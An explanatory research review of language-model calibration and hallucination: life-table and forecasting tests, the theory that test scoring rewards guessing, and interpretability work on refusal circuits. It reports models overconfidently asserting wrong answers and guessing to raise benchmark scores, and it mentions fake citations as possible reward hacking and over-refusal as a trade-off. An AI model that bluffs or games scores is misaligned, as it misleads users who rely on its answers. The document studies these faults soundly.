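Fourteen studies are too few to show much about whether models can predict replication, and an F1 score does not measure calibration. A proper test would ask a model for the probability that each of several hundred findings will replicate. The replications would have to appear after the model's training data ended, since a model that had read the results could be confident and correct without having judged the evidence.

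## Life-expectancy estimates and forecasts, where the odds can be checked

Official life tables show how often people die at each age. If a model assigns a 30% chance to its guess about a person's lifespan, researchers can compare that figure with the odds calculated from the tables. Michael and colleagues based a test on such tables in their 2026 study of 11 models. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses before seeing the results.

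### Six sets of questions

The researchers gave the models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They report that the models were 88% confident in their favoured answers on average and right 79% of the time. Their figures for individual models give lower averages, about 80% and 73% if every set counts equally. Either way the models were overconfident overall, but the size of the gap depends on how many hard questions a test includes. The results for each set, averaged here over the 11 models, are more informative. (The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

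| Set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing ages at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
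| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

On the two easiest sets, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the answers right on both, but its average confidence was 83% on the science questions and 76% on the reading questions. This counts against the first part of the thesis, that models are rightly sure of what is easy and settled.

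The average for the logic puzzles combines two different groups of models. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) got 96% of the puzzles right on average, with 94% confidence. The other seven got 37% right with 78% confidence. So accuracy was 59 points lower in the weaker group, but confidence was only 16 points lower. These figures come from only 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in the required format.

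### Ready-made answers

For HaluEval, the models judged answers that somebody else had prepared. Each prompt contained a short passage, a question and a proposed answer. Of these answers, 52% were true and the rest were deliberate hallucinations. The prompt presented every answer as one the model had given earlier, which may have raised its confidence, since Kim and Kang found that models favour their own wrong answers.

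Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers 96% on average. Even if it gave every true answer 100%, its average for the false ones must have been at least

$$\frac{0.957-0.521}{0.479}\approx 91\%$$

Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged 60%, so this was not a fixed trait of Anthropic's models. o3 had the best result, with an average of 54% and an ECE of 0.02. It could have separated true answers from false ones well, or it could have given nearly all of them about 50%. In the second case, its confidence would be calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to believe.

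A careful reader could usually check the answer against the passage, so HaluEval tests a model's ability to check answers more than its memory. This makes some models' high confidence more striking.

### How LifeEval works

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and minimum age, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at which he will die and states the probability that its guess is within a given margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. The answer is unknowable, as with the Confidence Bench questions on which many models were underconfident, but here the researchers know the odds that a guess falls within the margin.

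They took them from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex, the tables give $q_i$, the chance that somebody who reaches age $i$ dies before the next birthday. The chance that a person of minimum age $a$ lives to age $i$ is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between:

$$S_i=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

If the model guesses age $k$ and the range is $r$ years, the true chance that the guess is close enough is the sum over all the ages in the range:

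$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here is a case with invented death rates. Suppose that 16% of men who reach 90 die at that age, as do 18% of those who reach 91 and 20% of those who reach 92. A model hears of a man who has lived to 90 and guesses that he will die at 91. With a range of one year, the guess counts as right if he dies at 90, 91 or 92:

$$p=0.16+0.84\times 0.18+0.84\times 0.82\times 0.20\approx 45\%$$

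A model that stated 60% would be 15 points overconfident. If it had guessed age 90, the range would have included age 89, which the man has already survived, and the true chance would have been only 31%.

In most tests an answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over many answers. LifeEval gives a true probability for every question, and no grader has to judge how an answer is worded.

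### What the models did

The models were good at guessing ages. The best possible guesses would have had an average 56.8% chance of falling within the allowed range, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B scored between 53% and 55%. Their confidence was less accurate because it varied too little with the range. At the narrowest range, within 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. At the widest, within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

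The researchers also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval average | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

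The slope in the last row measures how much overconfidence rises with a question's difficulty, which is 1 minus the true chance that the best possible guess is right. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as much as the odds do, and about 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so its confidence hardly depended on the range. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

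Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the chat group also includes older and smaller models. The groups' slopes also overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers count as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.327.

Some models may also have memorised the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of just 0.040, so memorisation can't explain all of the good results. A model that recalled the tables also still had to turn yearly death rates into the right probability.

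Language models can be well calibrated at middling odds, as the best reasoning models are, at least for events whose frequencies people have recorded.

### The hard-easy effect as a statistical pattern

Psychologists had described the hard-easy effect in people by the 1970s. Michael and colleagues consider the simplest explanation to be regression to the mean, the tendency of a noisy measure to give values closer to the average than the thing it measures. Changes in difficulty affect accuracy directly, but they affect confidence only as far as the model notices them. Suppose that confidence $c$ follows the true chance of being right, $q$, at a fraction $b$ of the full rate around some central value $m$:

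$$c=m+b\,(q-m)$$

Then overconfidence is

$$c-q=(1-b)(m-q)$$

When $b$ is less than 1, this is positive for every question harder than $m$ and negative for every easier one. The pattern does not depend on a bias toward plausible claims or toward sounding sure.

The pattern can even appear in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a test's questions are easy, so that the model gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that it gets 50% right. The model can recognise which kind it is facing only three times in four. Among questions that look easy to it, 80% of its answers will be right, and among those that look hard, 60%. If it states exactly those numbers, its ECE is zero. But its average confidence is 75% on the questions that really are easy and 65% on those that really are hard:

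| Kind of question (invented) | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| Hard | 50% | 65% | +15 |

If tested on the hard half alone, the model would look 15 points overconfident, even though it had made the best use of what it could detect. SimpleQA has the same problem because its questions were selected.

The excuse is weaker for LifeEval because the prompt states the range, so it is easy to tell that a 1-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year one. The reasoning models also adjust their confidence almost fully, which shows that it can be done. The ends of the scale may explain part of the pattern, as they did with the ClimateX ratings, but a chat model that gives nearly the same number for every range is still making an avoidable error.

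### How much this explains

On LifeEval, GPT-4o's overconfidence grew by about 0.6 points for each point of difficulty (a slope of 0.604). Because GPT-4o also appears in several of the earlier cases, we can use this slope to predict its overconfidence on other tests and roughly estimate how much of the overconfidence about plausible claims comes from difficulty alone.

| GPT-4o moves from | Fall in accuracy | Predicted rise in overconfidence | Observed rise |
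|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA to SimpleQA (Chhikara) | 55 points | 33 points | about 38 points |
| SciQ to TruthfulQA (Wang and colleagues) | 42 points | 25 points | about 34 points |

By this estimate, a general insensitivity to difficulty would account for nearly nine tenths of the increase on obscure facts and about three quarters of the increase on misconceptions. The estimate is crude because the studies used different prompts, the observed figures rest on the assumption that GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, and harsh marking probably exaggerated its errors on TruthfulQA. Still, it suggests that plausibility isn't needed to explain most of the average gap.

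Plausibility could still be one reason why confidence fails to respond to difficulty. A false claim that resembles a true one gives the model little sign that the question is harder. Regression to the mean describes the effect of this weak signal but doesn't explain its cause. It also fits popular myths poorly if repetition makes a model more confident as it becomes less accurate, because $b$ would then be negative. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing confidence in plausible falsehoods with confidence on other questions that the same model gets wrong equally often.

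### Forecasts by AI systems

Forecasts of real-world events also belong to the uncertain middle, since the evidence does not settle them when they are made. No table gives the odds, but each forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared AI systems with its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, since 2024. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median, and scores both against the outcome.

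*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead over the ten best bots was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though individual Pros still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points, so the near tie applies only to the best bots.

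A separate comparison gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) adds that the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

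Like the Brier score, these forecasting scores do not measure calibration alone. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that a simple statistical correction to earlier bots' forecasts improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This suggests a calibration error equivalent to every forecast being about 13 percentage points from the true frequency, because 0.13 squared is about 0.017.

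### Calibration curves and a misread question

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup before kickoff. The models gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw, and these roughly matched how often each result occurred. In the same reply, each model also rated its confidence in the forecast from 0 to 1. Higher ratings tended to go with better forecasts, but the ratings were not calibrated probabilities. Web search improved the Brier score by only 0.023.

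Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also report small calibration errors, on 1,367 events from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. But they showed the models the current market prices, and a model that copied well-calibrated prices would be well calibrated too. The events contained 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, about 53 per event. If many of these were unlikely, such as a weak team winning a championship, these easy cases could have lowered the average error.

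The main contrary evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel gave five models 300 prediction-market questions without web search, found ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395, and concluded that all five were systematically overconfident. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", so a model that answered "no" should usually have given a probability below 50%. Most of the models often did not.

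| Model | "No" answers | "Yes" given below 50% | Published ECE | Confidence in own answer minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 15 points |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, so when it was 95% sure of "no", Nel's calculation treated it as 95% sure of "yes". The last column avoids this problem by comparing each model's average confidence in the answer it favoured with how often that answer was right. By that measure, all five models were still overconfident, but much less than the published ECEs suggest, and Claude only slightly.

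Without search, models also know little about many of these events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored about 0.216. Three of the four models may have been trained on data from after June 2025, but Claude Opus 4.1, whose data apparently ended in March, did best, so its forecasts contained some real information, though not much.

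Nel's data also show overconfidence at the top of the scale that does not depend on how the models read the prompt. When the models were more than 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Builders of forecasting bots seem to have learned to guard against this. In an autumn 2025 survey described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the prize-winning bots capped their forecasts to keep them away from 0% and 100%, and these bots tended to score higher than the other winners.

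## Birthdays and other facts with no pattern to learn

A blind guess at a stranger's birthday also has known odds, about 1 in 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use such facts to explain hallucinations. They prove that a base model will make false statements about some facts even if every sentence in its training text is true, because imitating the text well requires it to guess. They also argue that models keep guessing after post-training because the tests developers use to compare them reward it.

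### A guess with the right probability

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A base model would guess too. Text that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" almost always continues with a date, so a model that imitates text well will produce one. If it has never seen the right date and has nothing to infer it from, the best it can do is give each day a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are calibrated, because about one in 365 such guesses is right, but any date the model picks is almost certainly wrong.

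The false confidence comes from the wording. People who write "He was born on 3 July" usually know the date, so readers assume the model does too. The 0.27% probability is in the model's token probabilities, which the user can't see. Asking again can show that the date was a guess, as it did here, because the model gives a different one. This fits the SimpleQA results, in which how often o1-preview repeated an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct.

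Hallucination and miscalibration are therefore different faults. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the argument. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that always answers correctly with the same stated confidence never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%.

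### From writing text to judging it

A model trained only on true text could avoid errors by reciting that text or always writing "I don't know", but it would then be a poor imitation of text in general. To show that a model that imitates text well does make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging whether they are true.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The researchers prove that

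$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a false statement.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and false statements among all the plausible ones, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their sizes.
- $\delta$ is the gap between two shares: the share of the model's own output that lies above the acceptance threshold, and the share of the training text that does.

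The judge can go wrong by accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, and the judge accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share.

The judge can also reject a true statement. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 20% of the training text. They make up only 10% of the test, because half of the test consists of errors. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold must make up about 20% of its output, as they do in the training text. True statements can account for very little of that 20%, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be false. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the bound.

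The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration only on statements whose probability, according to the model, is above a single threshold. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, should make $\delta$ small. If a model gave too much probability overall to the statements above the threshold, it could predict its training text better by scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor. The slope of the training loss (the measure of prediction error that pretraining minimises) with respect to that factor equals $\delta$, and the slope is zero at a minimum.

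This is a weaker condition than a low ECE, which covers the whole confidence scale. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero without any information about which ones were true. The condition also compares the model with its training text, not with the truth. A model that answers "I don't know" about every stranger's birthday may have highly reliable confidence, but it has a large $\delta$ if the training text usually gives a date. So *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the theory, does not claim that reliable confidence makes false statements unavoidable.

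### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Kalai and Vempala connected the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

If we remove a passage that gives someone's birthday from the training text, and that person's birthday appears nowhere else, it would be new to a model trained on the remaining passages. The share of birthday passages that give a birthday found nowhere else therefore estimates how often a further birthday passage would be about someone whose birthday is not in the training text. If the share is 20%, this will be true of about 20% of further birthday passages. Alan Turing devised this estimate.

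The training text holds no information about the strangers' dates. For the purposes of the proof, we might as well draw those dates at random after training has finished. Any guess is then right one time in 365. If the text always gives a date and the model imitates it, the error rate is

$$0.20\times\frac{364}{365}\approx 19.9\%$$

The general bound gives nearly the same figure. For questions, the researchers count valid and false responses per question. Here there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. The model gives each stranger's true date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of these true dates and misjudges 10% of the test. With $\delta=0$,

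$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\times 0.10-\frac{2}{364}\approx 19.5\%$$

If the model instead answered "I don't know" about every stranger, it would make no errors, but $\delta$ would rise to 0.20 and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors.

The number of birthdays that appear once in the training data matters only because it indicates how many don't appear at all. A model can memorise the birthdays that appear once, so its errors need not involve them.

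The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ to allow for chance, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For a million examples this is about 12 percentage points, which reduces the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%. For a billion it is half a point. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that does about as well as the bound permits by memorising every answer it has seen and guessing the rest.

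Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because they would reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's. A calibrated base model would learn to decline to answer as often as people do and would guess the rest of the time.

The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Many real facts are less arbitrary. A person's name may suggest a birthplace, for example, which makes a guess more likely to be right. Kalai and Vempala also proved a weaker result that lets some unseen statements be likelier than others. *Innovation* (2026) restates their bounds and notes that one version becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, without a further assumption about how probable unseen facts are. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the relationship in practice.

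### Spelling, letter counting and invented references

Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, so a model that has read enough English can reject "Greatings" without having seen that particular mistake. It gets very little of the test wrong, so the bound doesn't imply that it will make spelling errors, and models rarely misspell words in practice. The bound doesn't imply errors on national capitals either, because almost every capital appears many times in the training text.

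Some errors occur despite a pattern because the model is badly suited to it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning in this way.

Invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, are harder for the theory to explain. Kalai and Vempala opened their paper with the example of lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting made-up cases. Yet the 2026 version notes that publications usually appear in several places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few should be one-offs. This doesn't contradict the bound, which sets only a minimum, but the count of one-off facts doesn't predict invented references.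 The researchers suggest that these may instead come from the way models store titles.

The bound is also uninformative for true-or-false questions, where $|V|/|E|$ is 1. For questions with two options and one right answer, the researchers prove separately that the model's error rate is at least the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the same family could achieve with any acceptance threshold. Birthdays are at the other extreme because they have so many possible wrong answers.

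### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about strangers. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise declined would never hallucinate. They begin their explanation of why assistants still guess with how tests treat "I don't know" as an answer.

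"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and GPQA for science. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 on that scale for being unhelpful, which is lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer with factual errors might get.

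A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and declining earns zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

The last premise is that developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models. If they do, the models that guess will tend to win. The researchers assert this and do not measure it, though it is plausible. They do give an example of how accuracy can favour the less reliable model, using two of OpenAI's small models on SimpleQA:

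| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. It answers an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rises by only 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra guesses are right. About 43% of the answers it gave without instructions were right, so it had evidently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong.

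The example also counts somewhat against the last premise. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test, so accuracy can't have been the only thing that mattered.

The incentive to guess is a better explanation of why models answer than of why they sound sure. If a marker would accept "probably 3 July" as readily as "3 July", a model gains no marks by leaving out "probably".

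### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy uses the scoring that Wei and colleagues had suggested for SimpleQA, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for none and a penalty for a wrong one. The tester chooses a confidence threshold $t$, states it in the question and sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. The expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score for answers with different chances of being right.

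| Threshold | Penalty | Blind birthday guess | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

Kalai and colleagues want testers to tell the model the penalty for wrong answers, and to use penalties in the main tests instead of adding more tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold one when it is low. A model that is told the penalty can adapt. Its choices also show its confidence without a written number, since a model that answers a question at a threshold of 50% but declines it at 75% has in effect placed its confidence between the two.

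In the 2026 version, the researchers tested stated rules on four leading models, using all the SimpleQA questions. They also added a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answered twice, judged whether the answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. Each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
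|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every score when there is no penalty, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. A penalty of 1 makes the check raise every score, whether or not the model is told the rule. Stating the rule also improves the models' scores without the check, Grok 4's most of all.

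Kalai and colleagues report that under stated rules the check helps at every penalty, including zero. But at zero they replaced the check with a procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined. The result at zero therefore doesn't show that a model can decline to answer and still achieve high accuracy.

The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at 75% means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right, although answering was worthwhile only above that level. These were strong models, but they were clearly overconfident when they chose to answer questions about obscure facts.

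### Objections and later tests

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because of rewards. It argues that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and declining, so incentives can change its style, but it must still generate something. Models do generate text this way, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more probable. The share of questions GPT-5-mini declined fell from 63% to 1.5% when its instructions changed.

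A more useful criticism is that the 2025 paper does not separate two causes of false answers. A model may give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training has rewarded it for answering instead of declining, and the analysis includes both causes without measuring either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes separating them with an experiment that compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

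Changing the scoring also can't give a model knowledge of its own limits. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule both to train and to test models. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85. According to the study, such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its true chance of success. A model can decline more often without declining at the right point. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which covers scoring rules stated to open models, makes this distinction in its title.

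*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating hallucinations unavoidably makes a model less useful, because a model that can't fully separate its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold some right answers too. It also argues that many reported improvements come only from making a model refuse more, which trades usefulness for fewer hallucinations. The invented model from the start of this reference, which was 85% confident in every plausible claim, is the extreme case, because any confidence threshold would make it assert all of those claims or none of them.

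Keeping the scoring rule secret can also make sense because it brings a test closer to ordinary use, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) keeps its rule secret when testing products that look up documents before answering, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%.

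Some testers have adopted penalties for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues cited the 2025 argument when they introduced AA-Omniscience, but they do not tell models the size of the penalty, so their test follows only part of the proposal. The best score in the first round was 4.8 out of 100. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, so none got a good score just by declining to answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic has also reported a net score with a penalty of 1. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit for a task if the model's documents contain a material hallucination, even if they meet every other requirement.

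Artificial Analysis has also added AA-Omniscience to its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. This comes close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, though several of the other tests in the index are still pass-or-fail. In version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%.

This formula has an odd consequence. Because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right, it can rise when the model answers more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79% of the questions correctly and 12% wrongly, which earns it

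$$10\times 0.79+5\times\left(1-\frac{0.12}{0.21}\right)\approx 10.04$$

points out of a possible 15. If it gave correct answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would earn

$$10\times 0.80+5\times\left(1-\frac{0.12}{0.20}\right)=10.00$$

So the index would slightly penalise a very accurate model for answering correctly instead of declining. For a model with 40% right, 30% wrong and 30% unanswered, it rewards an extra answer if the chance of being right is above about 59%. The threshold depends on a model's overall results, so the model could not work it out without them.

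It is unclear whether the new scoring has reduced hallucination. On the original AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell sharply between two OpenAI models but rose between two Claude models. Developers changed many other things between those models, so neither result shows what effect the scoring had.

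## How models recall true and false associations alike

A scoring rule can reward a model for declining to answer, but the model can decline at the right times only if its internal states differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers have found such differences. However, these differences mostly seem to reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and a model can recall a false association in much the same way as a true one.

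### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about people it doesn't know of. The researchers broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another. One group of features, active by default, makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for well-known people suppress this default group and the model answers "basketball". When the question is about the unknown name Michael Batkin, the default group stays active and the model declines.

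To test whether the features cause this behaviour, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then answered fairly consistently that he plays chess.

According to Anthropic, the circuit can also misfire without interference when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In a related case, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Its "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, it declined without this suppression. A familiar name was evidently enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by Karpathy.

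These are case studies of a few short prompts in one model, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. But other teams have found similar signals in other models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already identified directions in a model's internal states that indicate whether it recognises a person or a film. They found these directions with a tool trained on the base model, but the same directions controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training apparently used a familiarity signal that the base model already had.

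A newer open model, Gemma-4-12B, also has a signal of this kind. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing the model's internal state towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse every question about well-known names, and that pushing the state the other way ended its refusals about obscure and invented ones. Not every model becomes cautious about unfamiliar names. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

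### Following an association through the model

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined wrong answers that models give about subjects they know something about. One example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model could use this association to say that he studied in Chicago, which they count as true, or that he was born there, which is false. (Obama actually taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. "Worked in Chicago" would make the same point.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may still say that she was born in Portland, but without relying on any association with her name.

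A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the layer updates. Earlier research on factual recall suggests that a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" in three steps:

1. The early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states of his name.
2. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that lets one token take in information from earlier ones, carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
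3. The upper layers pick out the attribute that the sentence asks for, which should be Honolulu.

If "Chicago" wins at the third step, the first two may have run just as they do for a true answer.

For the experiments themselves, Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They put these to the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the person's name to the text after it and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. If $P$ is the set of probabilities before blocking, $Q$ the set after it and $M$ their average, the shift is

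$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\tfrac12\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

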